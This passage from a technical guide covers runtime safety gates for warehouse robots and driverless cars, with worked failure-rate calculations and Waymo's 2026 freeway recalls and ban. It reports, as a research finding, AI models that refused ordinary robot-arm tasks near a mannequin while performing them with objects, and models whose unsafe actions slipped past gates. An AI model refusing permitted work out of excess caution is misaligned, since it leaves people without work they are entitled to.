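1. *Sense the setting.* Collect readings of the robot's position, the light, the floor, the radio link and the people nearby, and confirm which version and gripper are installed.
2. *Match it to the approved list.* Compare the readings with the conditions in the release record.
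3. *Choose a response.* Continue at full operation, reduce speed, wait for human approval, or stop.
4. *Record the choice.* Log the time, the version, the readings and the response.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the gate should confirm that the monitors, the protective devices and the fallback still work. A robot with a worn brake may be in the right aisle on a dry floor, but the tests did not cover it in that condition. The survey also asks engineers to specify a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a responsible person for each condition. For aisle 4, with invented values, the main entries might be:

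| Condition | Signal | Start only if | Leave if | Response | Who clears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough light | Meter at the shelf | Above 280 lux for 30 seconds | Below 240 lux | Set the box down, then stop | Automatic |
| Radio link | Test message every 20 ms | Delay below 70 ms for 30 seconds | No message for 100 ms | Stop | Supervisor |
| Number of workers | Counter at the doors | Three or fewer | A fourth enters | Stop | Supervisor |
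| Dry floor | Moisture sensor and a check each shift | Both show a dry floor | Either shows water | Set the box down, then stop | Technician |
| Distance to people | Safety-rated scanner | Nobody within the separation distance | Someone comes close | Slow down, then stop | Automatic |

Slowing the robot is a suitable response only if it brings the robot back within its approval. It helps when a worker comes near, because a slower robot needs less separation distance, but not when a fourth worker exceeds the number permitted. Human approval suits decisions that can wait while the robot stands safely, such as whether to move a damaged box. The supervisor needs to know what the robot was doing, what the gate detected and how much time is left. The supervisor cannot approve anything the release record excludes, so if a fourth worker comes in, the supervisor has to ask someone to leave before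 restarting the robot.

The log should include slowdowns and refused actions as well as stops. The survey lists repeated replanning, falling grip quality and frequent safety interventions as signs that margins are shrinking, even when no single event counts as a failure.

### Unknown settings and separate thresholds

The gate should treat an unknown setting as not permitted. A setting is unknown if a reading is missing or out of date, if two sensors disagree, or if the combination of conditions is not on the list. Averaging readings that disagree is dangerous. If one light meter reads 400 lux and another reads 100, the average of 250 is within the approved range, although the robot may be working in too little light.

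The same rule applies if the gate crashes. Qin and colleagues designed their runtime system to halt all actions in that case, but acknowledge that halting can also cause failures when timing matters. A robot in an unknown setting should therefore enter a fallback state, which is not always an immediate stop.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a system's written limits do not always match the limits of the data that its learned parts can handle. Aisle 4 could meet every condition in the table on the first night that workers wear new reflective jackets, which the person detector has never processed. A light meter would not detect this change, but a separate check that compares camera images with the training data might.

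A gate with one threshold per condition can also switch back and forth. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain when communication delay exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay fluctuates around that value, the vehicle may cross the boundary many times without detecting the crossings. Outside its domain, the vehicle may still drive normally but be unable to bring itself to a safe stop, so the outcome of a fault there depends partly on luck.

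Separate entry and exit thresholds solve the first problem, and a margin helps with the second. Aisle 4 has an approved minimum of 200 lux. Suppose a failing lamp dims the aisle by 10 lux a second, and version 8 needs four seconds to set down a box and stop. It should start setting down its box at 240 lux, and should not restart until the light has stayed above 280 lux for 30 seconds. Between 240 and 280 lux, it continues only if it was already working.

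Both thresholds have to be on the safe side of the approved limit. If an engineer put one on each side, starting the robot at 220 lux and stopping it at 180, the robot could keep working in light dimmer than its approval allows. A margin does not help when the light changes suddenly, so version 8 has to be able to set the box down in the dark if all the lamps go out at once.

### Which means can carry a safety claim

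Ding and colleagues' humanoid had an onboard lidar that stopped it near obstacles, and its cell had a certified light curtain. The researchers used both but left the lidar out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliably it worked, what share of its own dangerous faults it detected, or whether it was independent of the rest of the robot. A device can support a safety claim only when somebody has answered those questions and checked that it stops the robot in time.

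| Means | Good for | What it can miss | Can it carry a safety claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map or geofence | Choosing the rules for each aisle | Wheel slip, an outdated map, people | Only with safety-rated positioning |
| Safety-rated scanner | Slowing or stopping when anything enters a zone | Body parts outside its field, and who the person is | Yes, for the zones and stopping times assessed |
| Learned person detector | Telling people from pallets, and reacting early | People or lighting unlike its training data | Usually not |
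| Badge | Letting trained workers through a door | Visitors without a badge, or someone with a borrowed one | Not for showing that an aisle is empty |
| Signed configuration file | Locking speeds, loads and features | Everything that happens in the aisle | Only for which limits are loaded |

Version 8 can use a geofence, a boundary on a digital map, to determine which rules apply. But if the wheels slip, the robot's estimated position may still be in aisle 4 when the robot is in aisle 5. Where such an error could injure someone, a steel barrier across the aisle is easier to justify than a geofence.

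A basic scanner cannot tell a worker from a pallet, so it stops the robot for both, which is safe but slows the work. A learned detector can avoid many of those stops, but its error rate depends on how closely the aisle resembles its training data, and a new version may change that rate. A sensible rule is to let an uncertified detector add restrictions but not remove them. The robot can then slow down early if the detector finds a worker beyond the scanner's warning field, but the scanner's limits still apply if it finds nobody.

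Certified devices are also becoming more capable. Begg (2026), in *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, describes a certified ultrasonic sensor for robots in shared spaces. According to InternetUA's *Нова система машинного зору відкриває шлях до спільних робочих зон* (2026), the American company Sensory Robotics obtained performance level d certification for SR-1, which uses 3D vision to create moving safety zones around robot arms. During certification, testers checked how SR-1 responded to equipment failures and situations that could endanger workers.

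Level d permits between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. That range covers only breakdowns of the safety function, so the integrator still has to check the layout of each aisle for places where the sensor can't see a worker, such as behind a pallet.

A signed configuration file sets limits without sensing the robot's surroundings. The person who approves version 8 for aisle 4 signs a file that contains the speed and load limits, and the robot checks the signature before it starts. If a technician then raises the speed limit from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, the signature no longer matches and the robot rejects the file. But an old file's signature stays valid, so the file should also name the robot, the version and the aisle, and include an expiry date. The safety controller should enforce the limits, because if only the movement planner reads them, a fault in the planner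 can let the robot exceed them.

### Why a second detector may add little

Suppose people make 50,000 entries into aisle 4 each year, and a detector misses 1 in 10,000, or five a year. The site adds a second detector that misses 1 entry in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both will miss the same entry only once in 200 years.

They may not be independent. A worker who kneels behind a pallet can be hidden from both, and a power cut can disable both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If $N$ is the number of entries, $p$ and $q$ are the failure rates of the first and second detectors, and $\beta$ is the share of the first detector's misses that defeat both for a shared reason, the expected number of entries that nobody detects is

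$$E = Np\,[\beta + (1-\beta)q]$$

| Arrangement | Missed entries a year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Two independent detectors | 0.005 | 200 years |
| A tenth of misses defeat both | 0.50 | 2 years |
| A hundredth of misses defeat both | 0.055 | 18 years |

Nearly all of the 0.5 missed entries a year come from the tenth of failures that the two detectors share. Replacing the second detector with one that fails once in a million times would still leave 0.5 a year, so money is better spent on separating the detectors than on a more accurate second one. Ding and colleagues describe 10% as a conservative common-cause figure for redundant safety equipment. That figure is for equipment failures, so applying it to missed people is an assumption.

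A missed entry does not always lead to an injury, since the worker may stay far from the robot. But misses can cluster. A detector with a dirty lens might work perfectly for months and then miss everyone for an hour, which is much worse than the same number of misses spread over a year. Regular self-tests shorten these failures.

To make the detectors less likely to fail together, the site could pair a camera with a pressure-sensitive floor mat, which does not need light or a clear view. The two should not share a power supply, clock or processor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also mentions shared calibration and training data, which are harder to spot because the devices may come from different suppliers.

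It is very hard to prove that the shared fraction is small. By the rule of three, showing that the second detector misses fewer than 1% of the entries the first one misses would take about 300 such entries, all caught by the second. If the first detector misses one entry in 10,000, aisle 4 would need 60 years to produce that many. Testers can provoke misses with smoke, glare and crouching dummies, but the results depend on which causes they thought of. The developer should therefore be sceptical of any safety case that multiplies two small failure rates.

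### A simulated test of runtime governance

Qin and colleagues, who proposed the environment profiles, tested a runtime gate on a simulated arm with a mobile base in April 2026. The robot's planning software could not command the motors directly. Each request went through an admission check on whether the current profile allowed the skill, and a policy check on details such as force and speed. A monitor then tracked the action, and a recovery manager could retry it, undo it, stop it or call a person.

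The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each of six methods. About half of the trials contained a request that broke the rules. In the others, the action began within the rules but then something went wrong, such as excessive force, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming too close. Separate tests measured recovery from failures such as a missed grasp.

| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during the action | Unsafe continuation | Recovery |
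|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks built into each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full runtime gate | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

AutoRT and RoboGuard are earlier systems that screen a robot's plans before it acts. Both intercepted as many unauthorised actions as the full gate, but neither did anything once an action had started. Checking requests only in advance therefore doesn't protect a worker who arrives halfway through a lift. Removing the monitor from the full gate raised unsafe continuation back to 100%, and removing the recovery manager reduced recovery to about 31%.

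The measured detection rate of 61.3% largely reflects the researchers' own settings. The simulated monitor detects each violation with a probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, set in advance for each profile, and these average 0.6. When the researchers raised the probability to 1, detection reached 96.4% and unsafe continuation fell to zero. The paper says the lower settings were chosen to avoid false alarms, but its results for different settings do not include a count of false alarms. The experiment therefore does not show how much useful work a more sensitive monitor would prevent.

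Unsafe continuation means that the robot carried on after a violation. At a rate of 22.2%, a robot in an aisle with 100 violations a year would carry on after about 22 of them. Many would be harmless, such as one retry too many, but others could involve a fast arm near a worker's face. No site should rely on a layer with that rate as its only protection for people.

The 22.2% rate of unsafe continuation also appears to leave out some of the most important cases, those in which a person came too close. Detection and unsafe continuation add up to 79.6% at every sensitivity from 0 to 0.6, and to 96.4% at 0.8 and above. The difference is almost exactly a sixth, which is also these cases' share of all violations. The monitor ignores them at the lower sensitivities, so the paper seems to count them neither as detected nor as unsafe continuation. Three of the four profiles in the main experiment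 ignored them, and adding them back would raise unsafe continuation to about 35%.

This is another reason to leave the proximity check on wherever a person can enter. The monitor seems to have caught nearly all approaches in the one profile that used the check. A real sensor would do worse than a simulated one, so a safety-rated scanner should still be able to stop the arm without going through this software.

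The 90.7% recovery figure should also be read with caution because it includes retries and other ways of getting back to work. Returning to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills have no way to undo their effects.

The checks added less than a millionth of a second before each action. On a real robot, passing messages between programs would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which is still fast enough for most arm movements. The researchers advise against putting such checks inside the fastest control loops, where the hardware and motor controllers have to provide the protection.

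### LEASH and hazards that a scanner cannot detect

A scanner can stop version 8 before it hits someone, but cannot detect that a cup of milk is above a power strip. This kind of hazard matters more now that general-purpose AI models can control robot arms directly. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built three gates for such robots:

- The *task gate* reviews the instruction and the camera images before planning begins, and can end the task.
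- The *action gate* reviews each movement or skill that the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the planner has to suggest another.
- The *commit gate* pauses a long skill just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something, since neither can be undone.

The planner has no standing permission to move the arm, because each approval covers only the current task, action or operation. Each gate bases its approval on a safety score between 0 and 1 from a fast AI model called Jev. Surprisingly, the commit gate, which handles irreversible operations, approves anything above 0.3, while the other two require more than 0.5.

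The researchers tested the gates by running 92 simulated tasks three times each and 13 tasks on a real robot arm once each. They counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or would likely have done so without intervention, such as by moving a knife over a hand.

| Model controlling the arm | Harmful runs in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harmful runs out of 13 on the real arm, without and with LEASH |
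|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

LEASH improved safety without reducing useful work. GPT-6 Astra's rate of safe success in simulation rose slightly, from 79.0% to 80.8%. The earlier filter, by contrast, kept a simulated arm safe mainly by immobilising it. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol together, LEASH added less than 2% to the average running time.

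It is not clear how much of the improvement came from the gates, because LEASH also gave each planner a written safety policy of 13 rules, which the planners without LEASH did not receive. The cost kept the researchers from testing the policy alone. Their logs suggest that the policy accounted for much of the improvement. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. The weaker planners ignored the policy more often, and more of their unsafe actions got through the gates.

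The gates also share the planner's camera images and safety policy, so if glare hides a hand from the camera or the policy omits a hazard, the planner and all three gates may fail together. Multiplying the failure rates of LEASH's layers would therefore underestimate the chance that they all fail.

LEASH is also too slow to protect someone who walks in. Each call to Jev takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 to 3.2 metres. Between calls, the commit gate monitors only gripper opening and pouring. A site would still need a scanner and a separation distance.

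The tests on the real robot arm provide little evidence about safety near people. None of the 13 runs caused harm, but the harm rate could still be as high as about 21% (with 95% confidence), even assuming the tasks were a fair sample. With LEASH, four models safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks. They did not complete the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a hand and giving someone a knife. The "person" was a mannequin, yet without LEASH these models declined even to move the robot arm. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models began at once.

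Zhu and colleagues call this difference between simulation and the real arm the Human-Presence Gap, and suspect that built-in rules make the models too cautious. Refusing is safer than waving a cleaver, but the clean record came partly from robots that did not do the job. A site that wants a robot to hand tools to workers would need to test that task separately. For version 8, gates like these could add a check on which items it places next to each other, such as bleach and ammonia, while certified equipment handles its distance from people.

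### Choosing a fallback when stopping is dangerous

Version 8 can usually stop at once safely in the fenced cell, as long as the suction stays on. If the emergency stop cut power to the suction pump as well as the motors, the box would fall. The developer therefore has to specify a separate stop for the gripper.

A driverless car on a freeway is a harder case. Suppose it stops in its lane, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, but about 114 metres from 65, which may be further than they can see around a bend. Slowing down and reaching the shoulder or the next exit is usually better. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues, which found that the timing of such a manoeuvre and the way the car stops both affect safety after a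 fault.

The best choice depends on what still works. A car that has lost its side cameras may be unable to change lanes safely, so stopping in the lane with its hazard lights on could be the least bad option. Engineers can prepare a ranked list of fallbacks, and the gate can pick the first one that the remaining equipment supports:

| System | Danger of stopping at once | Preferred fallback | What must still work |
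|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a freeway | Traffic hits it from behind | Slow down and reach the shoulder or an exit | Steering, brakes, and sensing to the side and rear |
| Arm holding a box above a walkway | The box falls if the suction stops | Hold still, then lower the box once the area is clear | Suction and arm motors |
| Humanoid carrying a box | It falls, possibly onto someone | Finish the step, stand on both feet, then set the box down | Power, balance and foot sensors |
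| Robot supporting a patient | The patient falls | Keep supporting until a carer takes over | Power and force control |

Before the system enters a setting, the gate should also check that a fallback will remain available there. If roadworks have removed the shoulder for the next two miles, a car whose fallback is to stop on the shoulder should not enter that stretch, even if it can drive there well.

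For a walking robot, the available fallback can change within a single stride. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate whether a humanoid could still stop safely from its current position. They took moments from recorded work, started the emergency routine from each one in simulation, and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling, hitting anything it should not or exceeding a joint limit. They then ran more simulations near the boundary between success and failure, where the network made the most mistakes. The researchers write the probability of a safe stop from state $x$ as $V_{\text{stop}}(x)$, and the monitor triggers a stop as soon as its estimate falls below a chosen level $\alpha$:

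$$\hat{V}_{\text{stop}}(x) < \alpha$$

The robot therefore stops while it still can, instead of waiting for somebody to press the button. The researchers ran the monitor on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. But the monitor only estimates the probability that a stop will succeed, so it can't support the same kind of claim as a certified brake. If $\alpha$ is 0.99 and the robot makes 200 emergency stops a year from states right at that limit, about two will fail, even if the estimates are accurate.

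The monitor is also specific to one version in one setting. Sun and colleagues trained it for a known task, a known environment and a fixed emergency routine, so a developer who changes the walking software has to retrain and retest the monitor. Their routine ends with both feet on the ground and the arms raised beside the body. A robot carrying a box needs instead a final pose that keeps the box close and low, and the simulations should include the heaviest permitted load.

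Dropping the box may sometimes be the better choice. If the robot is about to fall towards a worker, dropping 10 kilograms onto an empty floor could help it stay upright. But the box could injure a worker kneeling in front of the robot. The fallback routine therefore needs a reliable reading of where people are, or a rule that works without one, such as never carrying heavy boxes while anyone is close.

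If a fall can't be avoided, better control can still reduce the damage. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a humanoid kept its balance after its motors produced no force for half a second, and got up again after falls with a 2.7-kilogram load, on flat and slippery ground. This helps the robot return to work but does not protect anyone it falls on.

After a fallback, the robot should restart by itself only if nothing has gone wrong. Version 8, for example, can speed up again when a passing worker has left the scanner's warning field. After a fault or an emergency stop, somebody should find the cause and renew the permission before the robot restarts. Ding and colleagues built this into their humanoid cell. After the light curtain or the emergency button stops the robot, it stays still until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed the restart.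 The gate should also limit automatic retries, because a robot that keeps trying to lift a stuck box can turn a minor fault into a dropped load.

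## Widening, narrowing and withdrawing permission after release

Approval depends on predictions, for example that version 8 will make no more than one emergency stop per 100 hours in aisle 4. Once the robot is working, the developer and the site operator can compare these predictions with what happens, then widen, narrow or withdraw the permission. Waymo did all three with its driverless taxis on American freeways between November 2025 and November 2026, and California's regulator eventually intervened too.

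### What to watch, and when to widen

The site should count injuries, near misses, supervisor interventions and automatic stops separately for each setting, and every time the robot entered a place or condition outside its approval. It should also record how many opportunities there were for each kind of event. Ten near misses are alarming if workers walked past the robot 100 times, but much less so if they walked past it 100,000 times.

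Somebody should also walk the aisle every month with the written description and note what no longer matches. New shelving may have narrowed the aisle by 20 centimetres, or a new contract may have doubled the number of people on the night shift.

If the first 200 hours near people go as predicted, the site can relax one condition at a time. If it adds four robots, opens a busier aisle and raises the speed limit in the same week, and near misses then double, nobody will know which change to reverse. Uneventful nights in aisle 4 can justify more nights there, but not day shifts with visiting lorry drivers.

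Narrowing permission can rest on weaker evidence than widening it, because an unnecessary restriction usually means only some lost work, while someone could lose a hand if the robot is wrongly permitted to operate. The site can therefore suspend the robot immediately and investigate the cause of a problem afterwards.

The operator also has to choose between restricting the setting and rolling back to an earlier version. Rolling back makes sense if the fault first appeared in version 8 and version 7 has a good record in the same aisle. If both versions have the fault, only a narrower setting will help. Waymo had this problem, since its cars drove into freeway roadworks both before and after a major software fix.

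### How Waymo's freeway service opened and closed

According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025. Freeways are simpler than city streets in some ways because they have no crossings and few pedestrians, but roadworks put people on foot a few metres from fast traffic.

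Waymo described the first problems in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. On 11 April 2026 one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. An internal safety committee began reviewing the events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

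On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo halted public freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which a software update can often fix. This one covered only the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, so it applied to a version and a setting together.

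Waymo identified two causes. Sometimes a car failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car might detect every cone and still use the closed lane to get around a slow lorry. Tests that measure only how well the cameras recognise cones would miss this fault, so they also have to check where the car goes.

The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. It also responded better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and made more remote assistance available. It started the update on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

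Waymo was right to restrict the setting before it had a remedy. When it first filed the recall on 17 June, it told NHTSA it would update the report once a remedy was in place. It had taken a similar approach to floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo changed the scope of the cars' operations as an interim remedy while it worked on a permanent one, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026).

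Public freeway rides returned on 30 July, first in Phoenix. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow within days. Waymo could learn little from so short a gap, because the 13 entries in the June filing happened on just three days out of 38. At that rate, there would be about a two-in-three chance of five days in Phoenix passing without an entry. With the same amount of freeway driving, it would take 38 days without an entry to show with 95% confidence that days with entries had become rarer. Waymo had by then been operating on freeways again for five weeks, though the filing does not give the number of cars or miles.

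The entries resumed in the autumn. Waymo's next recall filing lists eight between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

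California's DMV cited two incidents when it acted. In one, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

Reports disagree about the dates of the two incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 5 and 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week. If KQED is right, the three entries into closed lanes on 9 November probably happened at the Burlingame closure. If Potter is right, the Burlingame incident came before the software update, and the entries on 9 November were a separate, later failure. Either way, cars still entered closed lanes after the update.

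The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also stopped its driverless freeway service in every other market. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished that fix on 6 November. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the only remedy for the freeway problem was still to keep the cars off freeways.

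### What the order closed and what it left open

The order applies to driverless driving on freeways, with or without passengers:

| Type of driving | In California | In Phoenix, Miami and Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless, on freeways | Barred by the DMV | Paused by Waymo |
| On freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel | Allowed | Allowed |
| Driverless, on city streets | Allowed | Allowed |

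The freeway ban is broader than the problem, which arose with closed lanes and police traffic control rather than on open road. But a rule allowing freeways except where lanes are closed would depend on the cars recognising closed lanes, which they had failed to do. With a map, a car can reliably tell a freeway from a city street. When a system cannot detect the boundary of its permitted setting, the permission has to be narrowed to a boundary it can detect.

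Similarly, if version 8 keeps missing kneeling workers in the warehouse, a rule that it may work only when nobody is kneeling would be useless. The site would have to lock the aisle while the robot runs, or remove the robot.

The state has no authority outside its border, but the cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin had the same weakness. The safety of people working on freeways there depended on Waymo choosing to stop. A developer with robots at several sites should likewise restrict a faulty version wherever it works in similar conditions, even if only one site has reported a problem.

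Officials can also close a much smaller area for a few hours. California's new rules let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. A company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

### Why a good average cannot clear one setting

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company also puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

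These figures are good evidence about the service as a whole, but they could hide a bad result on freeways. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and freeways make up 5% of Waymo's driving. Both numbers are invented. The fleet could then have these rates:

| Road | Share of miles | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95% | 0.084 |
| Freeways | 5% | 2.0 |
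| All driving | 100% | 0.18 |

In this example, the total is 82% below the human rate even though the cars crash on freeways twice as often as the human average. Nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway driving is that bad, but the 82% figure cannot rule it out, so anyone judging the freeway service needs a separate figure for freeways. Even that figure could hide a problem at closures, because it also covers long stretches of open road.

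The injury figure also includes little of the relevant experience. Waymo opened freeway service to the public in November 2025 and had to restrict it twice the following spring, and the data end before the entries in October and November. In July, Barmann noted that the freeway mishaps had caused no deaths or injuries, so the 13 spring entries do not affect the injury figure.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A road worker behind a row of cones gets little benefit from fewer crashes elsewhere and depends on every passing car staying out of the work area.

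### Whether incidents without injury justify closing a setting

Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated incidents". It presents its recalls as a normal part of refining the technology as the service grows, and says it is working with the state to resume freeway driving. The DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

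The two recall filings list 24 entries, and the lack of injuries is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each entry had the same independent chance of injuring someone, 24 entries without an injury would show with 95% confidence only that this chance was below about 12%. The evidence is weaker still because the entries are not all independent, since several cars can enter the same confusing closure, as happened at Burlingame.

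Eleven entries in the 40 days to 9 November is a rate of about 100 a year. If one entry in 100 ended with a car hitting a worker, about one worker a year would be hit, probably at high speed.

However, the freeway ban could lead to more injuries in total if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, even after counting the closures. Without freeways, passengers either ride with human drivers or take longer trips on city streets, where there are more pedestrians. Streets have risks too, and federal investigators are examining a case in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

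To decide whether a long ban is justified, the DMV would need to know how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly and how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The June filing gives neither number. If human drivers make this mistake more often per closure than Waymo's cars do, the case for a long ban is much weaker.

An event without injury should lead to a narrower permission if only luck kept it from being serious, as when a car drives at speed into a lane where people work and nobody happens to be in its path. If a car instead rolls a metre past a cone at walking pace on an empty site, a repair may be enough.

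Closing California's freeways to Waymo's cars was reasonable on this evidence, mainly because smaller measures had already failed. Waymo had tried better information about planned closures, a large software update and a second update in November, but its cars still drove into roadworks. A complete ban would have been harder to defend in April, after the first six entries into roadworks.

Waymo could have acted earlier in the autumn. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after the entries. According to accounts of the November filing, eight entries over five weeks led to a software update, but Waymo did not pause the service. A trigger written in July, such as halting the freeway service after the first entry into an active work zone, would have stopped the service weeks before the state did.

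### What to show before restoring permission

The DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. It will review Waymo's corrections and decide whether driverless freeway driving can resume, MyNewsLA reports. The department has set no timeline, according to Potter. The public description of the conditions includes no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence would be enough.

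An installed fix may not work. In December 2025 Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The cars already had updated software when Waymo filed the report. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo had reported that the fix was in place.

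A convincing case for reopening freeways would begin with the cause of each of the 24 entries and of the attempt to pass the police. Engineers could then rebuild those scenes in simulation and on a closed track. They should keep some closures hidden from the people who write the fix.

The cars would also have to be tested at real closures, with a specialist at the wheel to reduce the risk. The testers should count closures rather than miles, just as only hours near people count in the warehouse. By the same calculation as for warehouse picks, about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. If the specialist has to steer away from the cones, that counts as an entry. A hundred test cars that each passed two closures a night would reach 3,000 in 15 nights. Repeated passes of the same closure are weaker evidence, so the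 tests should cover many layouts and cities.

No car will recognise every closure, so Waymo should also test how a car behaves once it is inside one. The car should slow down, keep clear of people and get help from remote staff without blocking an ambulance.

The return should happen in phases, perhaps starting in one city with a cap on the number of closures the cars pass. The trial there needs to run long enough for a bad result to appear before other cities follow. Waymo and the DMV could also agree in advance which event would end the trial.

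### The Cruise suspension of 2023

California had withdrawn a much wider permission three years earlier. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman, and a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was then involved in the accident. The California DMV wrote in its order that, at a meeting the day after the accident, Cruise had failed to disclose that the car had pulled over. This manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury to the woman and might have caused some. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but not when it could injure someone nearby.

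According to InsideEVs, the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations, not just those on one type of road, and cited "an unreasonable risk to public safety". Cruise said it was reviewing the accident and that it developed driverless cars to save lives. As with Waymo, Cruise could resume driverless operations only after showing that it had corrected the deficiencies.

The difference in scope makes sense. Waymo's known fault was tied to freeways, so the state could withdraw permission for freeways and keep the rest. Omitting what a car did after a collision casts doubt on the company's reports for every setting, and the regulator relies on those reports. A warehouse owner who learned that a supplier had left a collision out of its log should likewise suspend the robot everywhere near people, including aisles where it seemed to work well.

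### Triggers, responses and conditions for return

Before version 8's first shift, the developer and the warehouse could agree that the engineer who repairs it should not also approve its return.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| The robot injures someone, or only luck prevents a serious injury | Stop version 8 in that setting at every site | Known cause, repeated tests with dummies, then one robot under supervision |
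| The robot works outside its approved setting without detecting it | Shrink the setting to a boundary that a lock, barrier or reliable map can enforce | Enough correct responses at the old boundary, including layouts the engineers had not seen |
| A fault returns after a repair | Withdraw the whole affected setting | A new explanation of the cause, an outside review and a longer test than last time |
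| A new fault appears that version 7 did not have | Return to version 7 once the robot is in a safe position | A corrected version that passes every affected stage again |
| Another site reports a serious fault in the same version | Restrict similar settings until the cause is clear | Proof that the fault cannot occur here, or a tested repair on every robot |
| The aisle, workforce or equipment changes | Use the nearest setting that is still approved | An updated description and new tests of whatever the change affects |
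| Automatic stops or supervisor interventions rise well above the prediction | Cut the speed or hours and add supervision | A rate back within the prediction for a number of hours fixed in advance |
| A sensor, the runtime gate or the fallback stops working | Move to a fallback that still works and keep the robot out of service | A repair and a test of the whole chain from detection to standstill |
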